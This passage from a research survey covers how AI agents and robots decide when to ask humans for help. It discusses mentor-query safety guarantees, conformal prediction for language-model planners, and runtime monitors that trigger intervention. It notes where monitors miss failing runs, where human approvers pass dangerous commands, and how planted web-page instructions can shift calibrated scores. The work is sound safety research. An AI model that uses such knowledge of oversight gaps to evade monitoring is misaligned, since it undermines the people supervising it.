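The paper assumes that a person's availability in one period doesn't affect their availability in the next. In practice, people often answer several questions in one sitting, and the paper points out that agents should have their questions ready when a session starts. Grouping questions could also make each interruption less burdensome, which would favour asking more at those times.

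Finally, a central controller sees the state of every task and chooses which question the manager answers. A real manager may prefer to start with the easiest question, and agents from different companies may have no common controller. Without one, an agent has little reason to consider how long its question delays the others, and the solo policy fails because it ignores this delay.

### What the robot studies add

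Some studies of robot teams also plan a person's time centrally, but under different conditions. *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams* (Cai, Dahiya and colleagues, 2022) studies robots that never need help, but whose tasks an operator can speed up by controlling one robot at a time. The planner knows how long every task takes with and without the operator. Even so, the scheduling problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. An exact solver took about 8 seconds for two robots with eight tasks each and nearly 5 minutes for three robots with 15 tasks each. The paper's own method therefore builds a schedule step by step and then removes choices that block improvements. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell) instead studies robots that can't continue without help, and plans the order in which a supervisor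 should assist them.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) adds the possibility that helping one robot teaches the others. Its 100 simulated robots share one control program, which learns from every human correction. The paper measures the robots' total reward relative to the time people spend helping them. Its best method gives priority to stuck robots, then uncertain ones, then those at risk of getting stuck. At the beginning, however, it leaves stuck robots idle so that people can spend their time teaching. This method achieved up to 8.8 times as much reward for the same human effort as the methods it was compared with.

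In the procurement model, an answer helps only the agent that asked. If the agents shared a memory, one answer about delivery times might settle several purchases, so that question could be worth answering first even if its own task were not urgent. The pairwise policy would not account for this benefit, because it includes only the delay that tasks cause each other.

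## Can asking for help guarantee safety with few questions?

Minimising average cost, as the purchasing agents do, makes sense when later successes can make up for a failure, but not when a mistake is irreversible. *POLAR* (2026), a study of agents that make payments and change customer records, points out that one such mistake can wipe out hours of correct work. Even an agent that avoids disaster at 99.9% of its steps has only about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting through 1,000 steps without one.

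Such an agent can't learn what is dangerous by trying it. It can ask someone who already knows, but constant questions would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Several researchers have therefore tried to prove that an agent can stay safe while asking less and less often.

### Learning from a mentor what is safe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces a series of T situations. In each, it either acts or asks a teacher, called the mentor, who supplies the action they would take. Every action has some probability μ of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent's aim is to maximise the product

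μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

which is its chance of getting through all T steps. It never observes these probabilities, because in real life people see only whether a disaster occurred.

Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 0.99 and the agent with 0.95, the regret is 0.04. Both the regret and the share of steps with a query should approach zero as T grows. In ordinary learning theory, only the average loss per step has to approach zero, which allows any number of disasters as long as they become rare.

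The agent also needs a way to apply an answer to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as asking again. If the situations are a distance d apart, the copied action adds at most L × d to the risk, for some fixed number L. With L = 0.1 and d = 0.02, the added risk is at most 0.002.

This assumption isn't enough. In the worst case, an agent whose query rate falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, 1,000,000 steps and 1,000 queries, with L = 1. At least 9,000 sections get no query, so the agent can only guess in them. It makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, each adding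 an average risk of 0.000025, which leaves it a chance of roughly 1 in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues require the mentor's policy to come from a known set with finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the set contains a matching policy for each possible combination of right actions. For example, if every policy in the set approves payments up to some limit, no policy approves a larger payment and refuses a smaller one, so the VC dimension is 1. The situations also must not be concentrated too heavily on a few cases. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the set must meet a stricter condition, finite Littlestone dimension.

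Under either condition, the agent keeps a weighted list of candidate policies. It asks the mentor at random steps and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answers. At other steps, it picks a policy from the list and looks for a sufficiently similar past situation in which the mentor took the action that this policy proposes. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

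The random queries limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. For example, 50 mistakes that each add at most 0.0001 to the risk add at most 0.005 in total. The agent uses a stricter similarity standard for longer tasks, and Plaut and colleagues prove that the harm per mistake then shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows.

### When actions have lasting consequences

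The 2024 result compares the agent and the mentor in the same situations, even though one bad action can lead to worse situations later. It also covers only safety, not useful work. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by starting the agent and the mentor in the same place, letting each face the consequences of its own actions, and comparing their total reward.

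The paper's example of the difficulty has two actions, one leading to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). Without help, the agent can't tell them apart. If researchers judged the agent only on the situations it reached, an agent in Hell would count as a success, because no action there could change its reward.

The proof splits the lost reward into the loss from reaching worse situations than the mentor and the loss from choosing worse actions in them. An agent that reliably avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense keeps both losses small. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the total loss over T steps is at most T + 1 times the total regret from the catastrophe problem. If that regret is 0.001 over 10,000 steps, the agent loses at most about 10 units of reward, or 0.001 per step.

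The agent therefore eventually performs nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help at a falling share of steps. But that share can fall extremely slowly. Ignoring constants, its upper limit is T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over a million steps, the limit is about 3% for n = 1 but 53% for n = 10. Halving the limit at n = 10 would take a task about 4 million times as long. An agent could ask less often than these worst-case limits, but describing a language-model agent's situation probably takes far more than ten dimensions.

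Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Part of it takes too much computing, and the agent learns only from the mentor's answers. They suggest giving the agent past examples to start with, which could greatly reduce the number of queries.

### A pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can outperform its mentor. The agent keeps a list of possible models of the world and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule. It then takes the most probable models until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold β, such as 95%, and picks the plan with the highest worst-case value across those models. It defers to the mentor if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. It also defers, with some randomness, when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the worst case of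 the agent's own plan.

In the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and its chance of deferring approaches zero. Designers can also raise β to make it as unlikely as they wish that the agent will cause an event that has never happened before. They don't have to describe the event or know in advance that it is bad, but the event must be simple enough for the agent's models to represent.

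The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. No observation before the event can count against this model, so until then it never loses probability relative to the true model. If β is high enough, the agent always takes this model into account. The worst-case reward for causing the event is then zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers.

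The required pessimism, β, can be extreme. The risk is at most (1 − β) divided by the probability that the agent initially gives to the imagined model. If that probability is one in a million, guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% through this bound requires β to be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter prove that deferring eventually becomes rare, but not how soon.

The agent's list must include the true world, and the calculation is feasible only when the list is very simple. The protection also ends once the event has a precedent, so if the mentor deletes a customer's records once, the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same. Neither Cohen and Hutter nor Plaut and colleagues tested their methods on language-model agents.

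### Asking when more than one option remains

Conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee that developers can already use. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that plan with a language model. Its method, KnowNo, handles instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. As *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) explains, the robot cannot verify which bowl the user means, so the method limits the risk of failure without checking individual actions.

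The language model lists four possible next steps, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and the robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the user for help. For example, suppose the cut-off is 0.25. If three options have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two remain, so the robot asks the user to choose between them. If the probabilities are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, only the first option remains, so the robot carries it out.

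The developer sets the cut-off using past cases where the right option is known. Suppose there are 99 such cases and the user wants a success rate of 90%. The developer ranks the scores the model gave the right options and takes the tenth lowest as the cut-off. In a new case of the same kind, the right option's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in this ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of reaching the cut-off. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. A poor model gives right options lower scores, which lowers the cut-off and leads to more questions.

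For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks, using the lowest score that the right option received at any step. Calibrating each step separately would give a much weaker guarantee, because a robot with a 90% chance of keeping the right option at each step could have only a 35% chance of keeping it through all ten steps of a task.

In their experiments, KnowNo came close to the requested success rate and needed 10–24% less help than other methods. In one test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items by a simulated person's preferences, and the target was 75%:

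| Method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a question | Tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0 | 0 |
| Add options until their scores reach a set total | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |

The savings are relative to another method that asks often. KnowNo's intervention rate was still 92%, so the robot finished few tasks without asking a question. With GPT-3.5 as the planner in a kitchen task, the robot still met the target, but it asked in 86% of cases instead of 67%. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planner to leave fewer options above the cut-off and reports substantially fewer questions.

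The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and only on average, so it excludes errors in carrying out the plan, such as dropping a bowl. In the kitchen task, 87% of plans were right, but the robot completed only 76% of tasks.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the robot is wrong when it acts alone. Suppose the robot asks for help in 67% of cases and the guarantee allows it to fail in 15% of all cases. If every failure occurred in the 33% of cases where it didn't ask, nearly half of its unassisted actions would be wrong and the guarantee would still hold. Failures in unassisted cases are also likely to do more harm, because when the robot asks and the right option is missing, the person can stop it.

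### Extending the method to language-model agents

*Conf-Gen* (2026) later applied the same mathematics to agents that use software. The agent makes several attempts at a web task, and the method guarantees a minimum probability that at least one of the selected attempts succeeds. A single attempt succeeded about 60% of the time. The method guaranteed a success rate of more than 65% with under two attempts on average, and nearly 80% with more attempts. But someone has to recognise the successful attempt, and an agent can't book five hotels to find out which booking is right. The paper suggests running the attempts in a simulation and letting the user choose a plan.

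*CORA* (2026) tries to close the gap in KnowNo's guarantee by keeping the rate of harmful actions, among those a phone-operating agent carries out, within a limit the user sets. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) uses completed runs to set a threshold for a risk score. When a new run's score exceeds the threshold, the method can send the run to a human, among other options. Sending every case to a human would be safe but useless, so the method first finds the thresholds that meet the risk limit and then picks a useful one among them.

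An average error rate can also hide the most important errors within a single action. Suppose an agent fills in 1,000 fields, ten of which are account numbers, and its only mistakes are five wrong account numbers. Its error rate is 0.5%, but half the payments go to the wrong account. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) therefore sets a separate threshold and risk limit for each type of field, such as recipients or passwords. This requires enough past cases of each type, which are hardest to collect for rare types.

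### Limits on missed help and false alarms

KnowNo needs past cases that resemble the new ones. Kiyani and colleagues avoid this requirement by adjusting their threshold as tasks arrive, while still limiting the share of useful support that the agent misses. The system can only learn whether support helps by requesting it, so it also asks in a small random share of the cases below its threshold. If support helps in one of these cases, the system asks more readily afterward.

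The guarantee holds for any sequence of tasks, but it becomes useful only after many cases. Suppose the system makes random checks in 10% of the cases below its threshold and adjusts the threshold in steps of 0.05. After 1,000 cases in which support would have helped, the proof guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that the share of them that the system missed is within 69 percentage points of the target. After 100,000 such cases, the margin is 6 points. Because of the random checks, the system also asks for help in at least 10% of all cases.

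In practice, the missed share settled at the target much sooner. Kiyani and colleagues tested three language models on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics. They set each target to the share the model missed when it decided for itself. A version that learned from the text of each task asked for less help in all 12 combinations of model and task. This is good evidence that the method reduces queries, but it counts every missed case equally, whether the result is a wrong sum or an irreversible payment.

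Other guarantees limit needless interventions. *E-valuator* (2025) points out that a well-calibrated score doesn't do this by itself, particularly when a monitor checks a run after every step, since each check can raise a false alarm. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a series of bets that the run needs intervention. Its system learns simple rules from past runs, such as "the agent repeated an action and the tool call failed". At each step, the system's stake grows if a rule applies and shrinks if none does. The system intervenes when the stake reaches a set multiple of its starting value.

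For example, suppose that in a run that needs no help, the chance that a rule applies is at most 20% at each step. The stake could then be multiplied by 2.14 when a rule applies and by 0.71 when none does. On average it wouldn't grow, so its chance of ever reaching ten times the starting value would be at most 10%. A system that intervenes at that level would do so if a rule applied at each of the first four steps, but not after only three. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for rules learned from limited data, with extra allowances for error, and checked the proofs by computer.

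When an agent using the small model Ministral 3 8B repaired software, the system stopped runs instead of asking for help. This saved 34% of tokens but stopped 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 120 runs in which the system stopped 32, including three that would have succeeded. If so, it caught only about 30% of the failing runs. Limiting false alarms protects people from unnecessary interruptions, but it doesn't make the agent safe.

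### When the assumptions fail

Every guarantee that relies on a teacher assumes that the teacher is available and correct. An agent that can pause before sending a payment can safely wait for an answer, but a self-driving car may have no safe way to wait. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher may not always be available and leave learning without one to future work.

Mistaken answers weaken the guarantees. If KnowNo keeps the right option in 90% of cases and asks for help in 60%, a person who chooses wrongly one time in ten could lower the success rate to 84%. Plaut and colleagues' agent becomes nearly as safe as its mentor, so the guarantee offers little protection if the mentor is careless. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, but supplying a safe action may be easier than spotting a dangerous one in a stream of requests.

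Conformal methods also need new cases to resemble those used for calibration. Lin and colleagues explain that this is difficult for agents because each step depends on the ones before it, and early decisions change which situations come later. Calibrating on whole tasks solves part of the problem, but KnowNo also relies on a short list of options with a known right answer, which a long programming task doesn't provide. A new model, a new tool or instructions planted in a web page by an attacker can change the scores, so a developer may need to recalibrate without knowing it. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which lets groups of language models pass multiple-choice questions to a human, calls for monitoring such changes and warns that its method provides no guarantees for individual cases or subgroups.

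Finally, Plaut and colleagues' agent has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. Their proofs assume that it can measure similarity perfectly, but nobody knows how to build a reliable measure. For example, instructions to delete a test database and a production database may differ by one word but carry very different risks, so a suitable measure would have to place them far apart. The models tested on HiL-Bench often failed to notice that they lacked a fact, which suggests that current agents can't supply the missing measure themselves.

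For some actions, an operator can avoid this problem by checking whether the action is reversible instead of whether the situation is familiar. *POLAR* puts a gate in front of an agent's tools that blocks any call without an acceptable way to reverse it. In tests, average reward rose for four of six airline booking agents. The gate needs no confidence score, but someone has to describe in advance how each action can be reversed. An operator could also have the gate request a person's approval instead of blocking the call, which would limit safety questions to actions that nobody can undo.
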